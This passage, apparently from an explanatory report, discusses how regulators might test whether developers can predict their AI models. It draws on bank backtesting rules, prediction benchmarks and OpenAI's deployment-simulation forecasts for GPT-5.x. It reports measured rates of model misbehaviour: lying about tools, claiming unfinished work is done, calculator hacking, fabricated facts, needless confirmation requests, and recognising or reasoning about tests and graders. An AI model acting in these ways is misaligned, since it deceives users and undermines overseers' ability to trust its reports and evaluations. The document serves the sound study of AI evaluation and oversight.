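The count determines the multiplier that supervisors apply to the value at risk when they calculate the capital requirement. With 0 to 4 exceptions, the bank is in the green zone and the multiplier is 3. In the amber zone (originally called yellow), supervisors add 0.40 for five exceptions, 0.50 for six, 0.65 for seven, 0.75 for eight and 0.85 for nine. In the red zone, with ten or more, they add 1. The add-ons are meant to make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98%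 of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the bank has to raise its estimates by about 13% to reach 99%, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.40.

A good model can still land in the wrong zone by chance, and a bad one can go undetected. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities, assuming that daily results are independent. The amber and red figures below follow from its tables by subtraction.

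| Share of days the model really covers | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone about one time in nine. A model that covers 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A small shortfall in coverage can mean a large error in the loss estimates. With normally distributed results, a bank whose model covers 97% of days would have to raise its loss estimates by nearly 25% to cover 99%.

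Moving the boundary reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject only 1.4% of accurate models, but they would accept 37.5% of models that cover 97% of days. The Committee found no single pass mark that kept both mistakes rare, so it chose three zones. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the amber zone can avoid the add-on by showing that its model is sound, while in the red zone the add-on is almost automatic.

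The Basel Committee made its test stricter without lowering the number of exceptions allowed. The version that took effect in January 2023 has the same zone boundaries as the 1996 version, and the multiplier still rises by a third, from 1.50 to 2.00. In 1996 the Committee only urged banks to develop the ability to count exceptions in two ways, using their actual trading results and the results they would have had if they had kept the previous day's positions. Banks now have to use whichever count is higher. The Committee also extended the test from the whole bank to individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of its own model. That limit is loose, because a desk whose model covers only 97% of days would stay within it about 96% of the time, although it may exceed a second limit, on smaller losses. An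 AI regulator could likewise keep the same tolerance and widen the scope of the test step by step.

Markets suddenly became much harder to predict in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found that nine of the most important US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter of that year, when accurate models should have produced fewer than one. The researchers then tried several standard forecasting models on a simple portfolio of shares and bonds, and even the best had six exceptions. They concluded that unusual markets explained the banks' results better than poor models did. The researchers work for the Federal Reserve, which had relaxed the rule. They acknowledge that the banks' cautious estimates may have kept the number of exceptions down.

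The 1996 rules allowed leniency when markets changed abruptly, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. *Market Risk* (2020), by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, notes that in March and April 2020 American regulators let certain banks keep their multipliers from the end of 2019. They later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March. According to Abboud and colleagues, freezing the multipliers reduced the capital that banks needed for market risk by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. The regulators feared that banks would cut back on lending and trading if their requirements rose while they were losing money. The European Central Bank (2020) also temporarily reduced its requirements.

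The episode supports the concern about repeal. Regulators relaxed a rule within weeks to avoid a rise of about 10% in the capital required for market risk, which is only one part of a bank's total requirement. They would face far more pressure over a limit that stopped every new AI model. The episode also shows a weakness in judging predictors by what others can achieve. It was reasonable not to blame the banks, since the best standard models did no better, but an AI model is not made safer to release by the fact that nobody can predict it.

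The comparison with banking fails in two ways. Banks get a new outcome every trading day, and supervisors who wrongly pass a model can correct the mistake after the next quarterly count. An AI regulator could run 250 test prompts in an afternoon, but the answers would not show what happens in use. The results also might not be independent, because one misunderstanding of the model could make many predictions wrong at once.

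A single exception is also rarely a disaster for a bank. The nine banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, with calculated losses of $6.3 billion, or about $110 million per exception. New trades during the day more than made up for those losses. The Basel rule can tolerate four exceptions a year because a bank can normally survive all four, but a regulator could not accept even one case of an AI model helping someone release a deadly virus.

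## Predicting task results instead of exact outputs

A regulator can also relax Turner's test by asking for less detailed predictions. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Turner considered asking only for a prediction of the algorithm a model will write in a coding task, but thought this "way too easy".

He didn't say why, but an example suggests a reason. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that finds the shortest route between two towns on a road map. Dijkstra's algorithm is the textbook answer, and a programmer who had never used the model would predict that it would choose that algorithm. The same prediction would be right for dozens of other models, so getting it right is no evidence that the developers understand theirs. To predict the tokens, they would also have to know how their model names variables and lays out code.

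The difficulty depends on what the developers have to predict about the program. A model may choose Dijkstra's algorithm and then make a mistake implementing it, and developers can't tell from a textbook whether it will. Most researchers who favour task-level results ask whether the model will succeed, and predictors have often judged this poorly.

### The case for predicting results

People usually decide whether to use a system by what it achieves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them to their destination safely, but they don't need to predict each of its actions, and they want it to be free to choose the route. Someone who asks a model to write a wedding invitation wants text they would not have thought of themselves, so full predictability would defeat the purpose.

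The paper also gives a statistical reason for predicting task results. Study can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but the rest comes from chance, such as the movements of other drivers or the random draw of each token, and study cannot remove it. Chance strongly affects the exact course of a car's journey but probably has less effect on whether the car arrives safely, so understanding the car helps more in predicting safe arrival.

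Many different wordings can also have the same effect. Say that a patient asks whether to take a medicine with food. The model begins half of its answers with "Yes" and half with "Take", and all of them give the same correct advice. If the developer predicted 0.9 and 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler error is:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats

This is ten times a tolerance of 0.05, even though the patient gets exactly the advice the developer expected. In another case, the patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and they are not. The developer predicts that the model will answer "Yes" in 2% of runs and "No" in 98%, but the actual figures are 5% and 95%. The error is only 0.016 nats, so the developer passes easily, although the model gives the dangerous answer two and a half times as often as predicted.

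A task-level test can miss harm that occurs along the way. A program may work but contain a security hole, and an agent may finish its task after deleting files it had no reason to touch. The judge can define success to exclude such cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* allows predictions of any measurable outcome, including safety and fairness, and one of its examples is a filter that rejects a prompt if the reply will probably break the provider's safety rules. But the definition can only exclude side effects that someone has thought of, while a test of next-token probabilities doesn't require anyone to list side effects in advance.

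### Chan's procedure

Chan designed his prediction evaluations for task-level results. Suppose a developer applies for a licence to release a high-risk model. In its initial evaluations, the model attempts 100 tasks that involve breaking into a practice computer network. The regulator then writes new tasks, perhaps on networks with different software and defences, and describes them in detail. The developer's team predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the model will succeed at each new task, working in a monitored environment where they cannot run it. The regulator or the developer then runs the tasks, and the regulator grades the predictions. If the developer runs them, someone has to make sure it doesn't adjust the results to fit its predictions.

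Larger differences between the new tasks and the initial ones make prediction harder, but they also make the test more like public use. Chan suggests changing the tools available to the model, such as web search, because users will connect a released model to tools that the developer never tried. The regulator could also vary how the environment responds to the model's actions, or change the task itself. For example, if the initial evaluations cover help with one set of chemical weapons, the new ones could cover a different set.

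Chan is unsure whether to test realistic, high-stakes uses or simpler artificial settings. What is learned about a model in one use may not apply to another, which favours testing the dangerous uses directly. But simple settings can give clearer insights. In one experiment he cites, language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" tended not to learn "B is A". That result is easy to interpret, but it is hard to say what it implies for any particular product.

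Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as evidence of poor understanding. This works only if the model succeeds at about half of the tasks. Otherwise, a team can score well by always giving the more common answer. The regulator could choose a more even mix of tasks or compare the team with Chan's control group. It could also ask for probabilities, because a "yes" doesn't show whether the team was 51% or 99% sure.

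Chan lists several ways the regulator could limit what the team knows. It could describe the new tasks only in general terms, describe only some of them, or hand over fewer of the initial results. It could also limit what the team does by restricting its contact with the model, its time or its computing power. For example, a limit on computing power would make it harder to train a close copy of the model and run that instead. Chan leaves the choice of limits to future research, but warns that they must not make accurate prediction impossible even for a well-understood model.

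A regulator could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose a team has learned that its model loses track of any task that takes more than 50 steps. If the regulator says only that the new tasks "concern network security", the team can't use what it knows, because it can't tell which tasks are long. A regulator could check its limits by first running the test on an older model that specialists understand well. If the specialists also failed the test, the limits would be too tight.

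### What a tighter tolerance costs

PredictaBoard, the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, replaces the team with a program called an assessor. Before a model answers a prompt, the assessor estimates the probability that the answer will be acceptable. The user sets a threshold and rejects every prompt whose estimated probability is below it. The accepted share is the fraction of prompts that remain. Rejected prompts might go to a person or to another model.

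Suppose an assessor ranks ten prompts from the most to the least likely to succeed, and the model's answers turn out to be right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The user can accept any number of prompts from the top of the list:

| Prompts accepted | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% |
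| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |

With a tolerance of 20%, the user can accept seven prompts (70%). With a tolerance of 10% or 5%, the user can accept only four (40%), because the fifth adds a wrong answer and too few right answers follow it to bring the error rate back within the tolerance.

A perfect assessor would have put all seven right answers first. The user could then have accepted eight prompts at a 20% tolerance and seven at 10%. The actual assessor's mistakes reduced the number of accepted prompts by one at 20% and by three at 10%.

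Here, unlike in Turner's test, "tolerance" means a limit on the model's mistakes on the accepted prompts. It corresponds to ω, the minimum quality in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. A poor assessor leaves the user with fewer prompts to accept, or none, rather than failing a pass mark.

The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of prompts rejected. In the example it starts at 70%, the model's accuracy when the user rejects nothing. By convention it ends at 100%, when the user rejects everything. Pacchiardi and colleagues read the accepted share off this curve at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and also report the area under the curve, which summarises all tolerances in one number. A less accurate model can have a larger accepted share than a more accurate one if its failures are easier to predict.

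Another common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only how well the assessor ranks the answers. It is the chance that the assessor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten prompts give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the assessor ordered 17 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5.

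### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions on many subjects. They trained assessors, which are simple classifiers that predict a model's results from a numerical summary of each question's text. They combined four kinds of summary with three kinds of classifier, which gave 12 assessors for each model, or 492 model-assessor pairs. Each assessor learned from one model's results on one part of MMLU-Pro and then predicted that model's results on another part. It could not use the model's answers or internal activity.

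Most of the assessors did little better than chance, and some did worse. The best had an AUROC of about 0.7. To test assessors on unfamiliar material, the researchers also trained some on MMLU-Pro and tried them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of demanding reasoning problems. The accepted shares below are the highest that any pair reached at each tolerance.

| Questions | 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
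|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (familiar) | 84.8% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (unfamiliar) | 49.5% | 4.0% | 0% |

The 84.8% acceptance rate is less impressive than it looks, because the model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, answered about 75% of all the questions correctly. The assessor only had to reduce the error rate among accepted questions from about 25% to 20%. It did this by rejecting 15% of the questions, roughly half of which the model would have answered correctly. At a 10% tolerance, the assessor had to find most of the failures, and the share of questions it accepted fell sharply.

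The best pair of system and assessor at one tolerance may not be the best at another. Two versions of GPT-4o, each paired with the same kind of assessor, had the same area under the curve, 0.850. The pair with the May 2024 version accepted more questions at a 20% tolerance (85% against 81%), while the pair with the August version accepted more at 10% (22% against 19%). Neither pair accepted any at 5%. A regulator therefore has to choose the tolerance before it can say which system is more predictable.

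The drop on unfamiliar questions is partly due to missing GPT-4o results for BIG-Bench Hard. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appears in leading pairs on both sets. Its accepted share fell from 23% on familiar questions to 11% on unfamiliar ones at a 20% tolerance, and from 5% to 3% at a 10% tolerance, although the two assessors used different text summaries. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the assessors' probabilities worsened more than their rankings. They also note that tolerances below 5% left almost nothing to accept even on familiar questions, and that catastrophic risks call for tolerances that low.

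Other assessors might be much more accurate than the ones in PredictaBoard, which were baselines for other researchers to beat. A summary of a question's text also may not capture what makes the question hard. ADeLe, a later method that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes, rates each question by how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as quantitative reasoning. An assessor that used these ratings for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek had nearly perfect calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. For example, when it gave the models a 70% chance of success, they succeeded about 70% of the time.

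Rejecting inputs can also sacrifice few correct answers when a model has obvious weaknesses. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3 models converting messy data to a standard format, researchers rejected only the inputs with less than a 1% predicted chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Avoiding the remaining failures would have meant rejecting inputs on which the model had a real chance of success.

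### How well people predict success

In 2024 Carlini published *A GPT-4 capability forecasting challenge*, an online game in which players predict how well GPT-4 will do on various tasks and then learn how well calibrated they were. He warns players that overconfidence is especially hard to avoid. In the same year, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people who have seen a model answer one question judge whether it will answer another correctly. Their *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people expected too much of the models.

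*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted well whether language models would answer it correctly. But people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot a model's mistakes.

Experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which the paper also describes, suggest why. They ran two online experiments and a real-world test with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. They stopped trusting it when it failed a question they considered easy and trusted it too much when it solved a hard one, although neither result revealed much about its abilities. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, while a calibrated predictor would have scored 0.15. Many participants then gave the AI every task or none, although giving it only some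 would have served them better.

These were ordinary users. Chan's predictors would be specialists with a file of test results, so they should do better, but they could make the same error. For example, a team that watches a model solve a very hard network task may assume it can solve all the easier ones.

### Asking the model

A developer could also ask the model to predict its own results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

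The experiment left out models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report whether it had succeeded, so its estimate would not be a prediction. A regulator would have the same problem if it let developers consult the model.

If a model's estimates are all too high by a similar amount, the developer can correct them. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that when models estimated the probability of facts about individual cases, their estimates in a given domain were often consistently too high or too low. It also found that asking a model to rate its skill from a task description was a comparatively unreliable way to predict success, and that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset. This variation is a problem for Chan's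 procedure, which uses results from one set of tasks to predict results on others in the same category.

The model's internal activity may be more informative than its stated confidence. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), researchers recorded this activity after a model had read a mathematics or coding problem but before it had written anything. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the recorded numbers, to predict how often the model would succeed. The probes produced usable estimates, and the researchers used them to send each problem to the model most likely to solve it. However, to record the activity, the developer has to run the model on the problem, even if only briefly, and Chan's monitored environment would prevent this.

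### Agents on long tasks

Nobody could list in advance the hundreds of steps an agent may take to finish a task, but its chance of success can still follow a simple pattern. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that the time a human expert would need predicted well whether an agent would succeed on HCAST, a set of software and cybersecurity tasks. The explanation is that every step is another chance to fail. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

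Other researchers estimate difficulty from the results of many agents, with a method that psychologists developed for exams. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses the simplest version, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of completing a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of completing one of difficulty 2. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that the difficulty value, β, can reflect factors other than how hard the work is, such as strict grading or a task that is impossible as written. Flawed grading is common, and the paper reports that problems of this kind can make estimates of an agent's performance wrong by up to 100% on widely used benchmarks. A predictor may therefore be learning the grader's quirks.

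In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge and colleagues estimate θ and β from the features of agents and tasks to predict results on tasks that no agent has tried. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and 0.786 with only the text of the problem. *Messier* (2026), which combines tasks from many benchmarks, had less success with task descriptions. Its predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.484 with the actual ones, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.465 for a simple baseline. Adding information about the environment, the available actions and the correct answer raised the correlation to 0.508. The descriptions were more useful for ranking tasks within a single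 benchmark.

The 0.841 gives Turner's objection some support. In the exam formula, a single number represents everything about the agent, and the rest of the prediction comes from the task. A developer could score well by knowing little more than which bugs are hard and roughly how good its agent is. Similarly, in an older contest between agents in a simulated animal-intelligence test, predicting each agent's average success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.176, and adding all the features of the tasks improved it only to 0.148. A regulator could account for this by using the exam formula as a baseline and crediting developers only for predictions that improve on it.

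Knowing exactly how difficult a task is still leaves much unpredicted, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that tried to fix two bugs from the Django web framework ten times each. It fixed the first bug nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a 10% chance of failure to every run on the first bug and a 90% chance to every run on the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten runs the same score.

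The same pattern appeared in much larger collections of runs. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5, or chance level, within a task. Programs that monitored the early part of a run did little better within a task, at 0.50 to 0.55, though their predictions improved later in the run. The within-task AUROC would have to be about 0.84 to 0.93 to make stopping failing runs early worthwhile.

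Yes-or-no predictions are difficult when an agent solves a task in some runs and fails it in others. In one collection, two models attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each. One model had both successes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%. If an agent solves a task in six runs out of ten, a developer who answers "yes" will be wrong 40% of the time, however well they understand the agent. To test developers fairly on such tasks, evaluators would ask how often the agent will succeed and run each task enough times to check.

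## Forecasting how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur

Running a task several times gives a success rate, but only for tasks that an evaluator chose. A company about to release a chatbot also wants to know how often the model will misbehave in the conversations people have with it. If users receive 100 million replies a day, a misbehaviour that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies will occur 35,000 times a day. The company can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing which conversations will go wrong.

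OpenAI forecasts these rates with deployment simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues presented in June 2026. Three of them had published a precursor, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, in December 2025, and the newer paper uses refined versions of its misalignment categories.

Turner and Chan would both forbid the developer to run the model on the test prompts. Williams and colleagues run it on a large sample of old conversations to predict its behaviour in conversations that haven't happened yet. The method resembles an opinion poll, which can forecast an election closely without explaining why people vote as they do. An accurate forecast is good evidence that the replay was realistic, but weak evidence that the developers understand the model. So Turner's hope that companies would fund interpretability research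 to pass doesn't apply to this test.

### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
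4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for the graders, which are language models that label each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for train times, then asked it to look again because the answer was out of date. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's reply to the second request and have GPT-5.4 write one instead. If GPT-5.4 claims to have checked the timetable when its search failed, the grader labels the reply as lying about tools. The grader gave this label to about 198 in 100,000 simulated replies, and the researchers used that rate as their forecast. After release, the rate was 207 in 100,000.

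The researchers freeze the graders because switching to a stricter one would raise the measured rate even if the model's behaviour had not changed. But freezing hides a grader's consistent mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can match the later measurement even though both are half the true rate.

Each simulation covers a single reply, so it misses how a user might react differently to the new model and take the conversation in a new direction. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

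The forecasts are judged by three standards. The first is that an audit after release finds no important kind of misbehaviour that the forecasts left out. The second is that each known kind became more or less common, as forecast. The third, and most demanding, is that the forecast rates are accurate. If a rate rises from 10 to 40 per 100,000 and the forecast was 12, the forecast has the right direction but is too low by a factor of 3.3.

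### What the researchers tested

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the three releases after GPT-5, for a total of 60 forecasts. Eleven of the 20 involve harmful content, such as hate or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

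The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which people may well prefer for sensitive subjects.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. A model fails much more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert one rate into the other. For each misbehaviour, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to the results of the three earlier models and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. A line fitted to three points gives only a rough estimate, and this baseline is available for only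 nine kinds of harmful content. The other method, the no-change forecast, predicts that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

### New kinds of misbehaviour and the direction of change

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, although it could not rule out kinds rarer than about 3 per 100,000. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, provides a better test of the audit. The researchers, who already knew about this misbehaviour, ran the audit on a simulation of that release and found that it would have revealed the problem in advance. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one misbehaviour, and a fairly common one.

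Across the three forecast releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 when the simulation had predicted a fall. When the researchers included the dishonesty categories, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

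The gap between 12 and 7 is partly due to the scoring. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where neither model failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. Counting them against the prompts is still fair, since a test that every model passes cannot warn of a rise, but the prompts missed these changes because they were too easy, not because they predicted a change in the wrong direction. If small changes are also counted, the simulation scores 20 out of 27 and the challenging prompts 16.

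### The no-change forecast

Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that they lay on a straight line. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x. The no-change forecast does almost as well on both measures. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying the GPT-5.2 rates, with median errors of about 1.47x and 1.53x respectively. The correlations are high mainly because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and this hardly changes from one model to the next.

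In the formal comparison, the researchers used their proper scoring rule instead of multiplicative error. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The rates below, all per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the results were.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 actual (no-change forecast) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 actual | No-change error | Simulation error |
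|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2x | 1.04x |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6x | 1.3x |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.01x | 1.09x |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 2.5x | 3.0x |
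| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2x | 21x |

The scoring rule gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so a few of them decided the outcome. The simulation would have had a better average than assuming no change if fabricated facts had been left out, and a clearly worse one if lying about tools had been left out. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the simulation is better overall, but it doesn't show that it is worse either.

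Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to how little changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and partly to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when the true change is small. The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably emphasises the large changes because they matter most to a decision about release, but this selection guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least 1.5x in every case. A developer also can't make the selection before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the simulation's 92% accuracy on the direction of change (12 of 13) but not how it compared with the no-change forecast.

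A regulator could use the no-change forecast as a minimum standard. Any developer that monitors its current model can produce one without running the new model. Suppose the regulator allows an error of up to 2x and passes any developer whose forecasts are that accurate for at least 13 of the 20 misbehaviours. For GPT-5.4, the simulation would have passed with 15, but the no-change forecast would also have passed, with 13. Unless the pass mark is higher than the no-change forecast's score, a developer can pass without learning anything about the new model.

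The no-change forecast can never predict a rise, though, and regulators most need warning of rises. The rates of five of the 20 misbehaviours at least doubled in GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast a rise for three of them (hate, extremism and lying about tools) and a fall for the other two (emotional reliance and calculator hacking). A test that scored large rises separately would credit developers for the three warnings and penalise them for the two false reassurances.

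### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts changed

The researchers preregistered their forecasts, meaning they filed them with a public registry along with the rules for judging them. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and used real conversations from 12 to 26 March for scoring. After making the simulation more realistic, they filed new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, and afterwards found and corrected two errors.

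The table shows how often the simulation had the better score in each version. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were really no better than the baseline, so a small value is evidence that the simulation is better.

| Version | Better than no change | p-value | Better than challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
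| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both errors had favoured the simulation. A programming mistake had made the challenging-prompts estimates less accurate. The researchers had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look wrong by more than 4x instead of 1.2x.

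The final p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the result as confirmatory, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts are the only ones the researchers made entirely before release, and they show no significant advantage over either baseline. The April forecasts are still informative if nobody had seen the outcomes before the researchers filed their predictions. The registry proves the filing date, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the team had seen by then.

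### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the live product, for example if a search tool returns different results or the software that runs the model has different settings. It can also fail because people's conversations with the new model differ from those they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes after release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This replay uses the same model and conversations as the live product, so any difference between its rate and the real rate comes from the environment. If its rate differs from the original forecast, the change in conversations is the cause.

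Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 20, and replaying the old model's conversations gave 25. The environment halved the rate, an error of 2x. Using the older conversations then raised it by a quarter, an error of 1.25x in the other direction. The errors partly cancel, so the forecast is off by 40/25, or 1.6x. A forecast can therefore be good because two errors offset each other, and fixing one of them may make it worse.

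For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5x instead of 21x. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they ran the model through different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should have far fewer extreme errors.

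However, the 2.5x figure may be optimistic for other releases, because people used GPT-5.4 in much the same way as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method will still work when a model's abilities change suddenly. If a new model can book flights, for example, users will make requests that rarely appear in older conversations.

In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next, although the largest changes between models exceeded the weekly variation. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions. The researchers had sampled GPT-5.2 conversations from a long period that ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the first GPT-5.4 conversations in the comparison. They now think it would probably have been better to use the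 most recent conversations.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast from that test will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Because real users wrote them, old conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than prompts written by testers. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a whole exchange came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would deceive or disobey. They also looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

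| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge thinks it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious features of traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

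The comparison leaves out one difficulty of a real forecast, in which the new model sees an older model's replies and might recognise the test from them. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations, so any earlier replies were in its own style. The GPT-5.4 results offer some reassurance, because in that simulation GPT-5.4 continued conversations that began with GPT-5.2. The graders found it mentioning a test in 2.7 replies per 100,000, close to the 2.2 they found after release. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and a more capable model may notice subtler clues than GPT-5.2 did.

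### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, to read files, run programs or send requests over the internet. The files and websites have usually changed since the original task. If the researchers gave an untested model access to live systems, it could do the damage they are trying to forecast.

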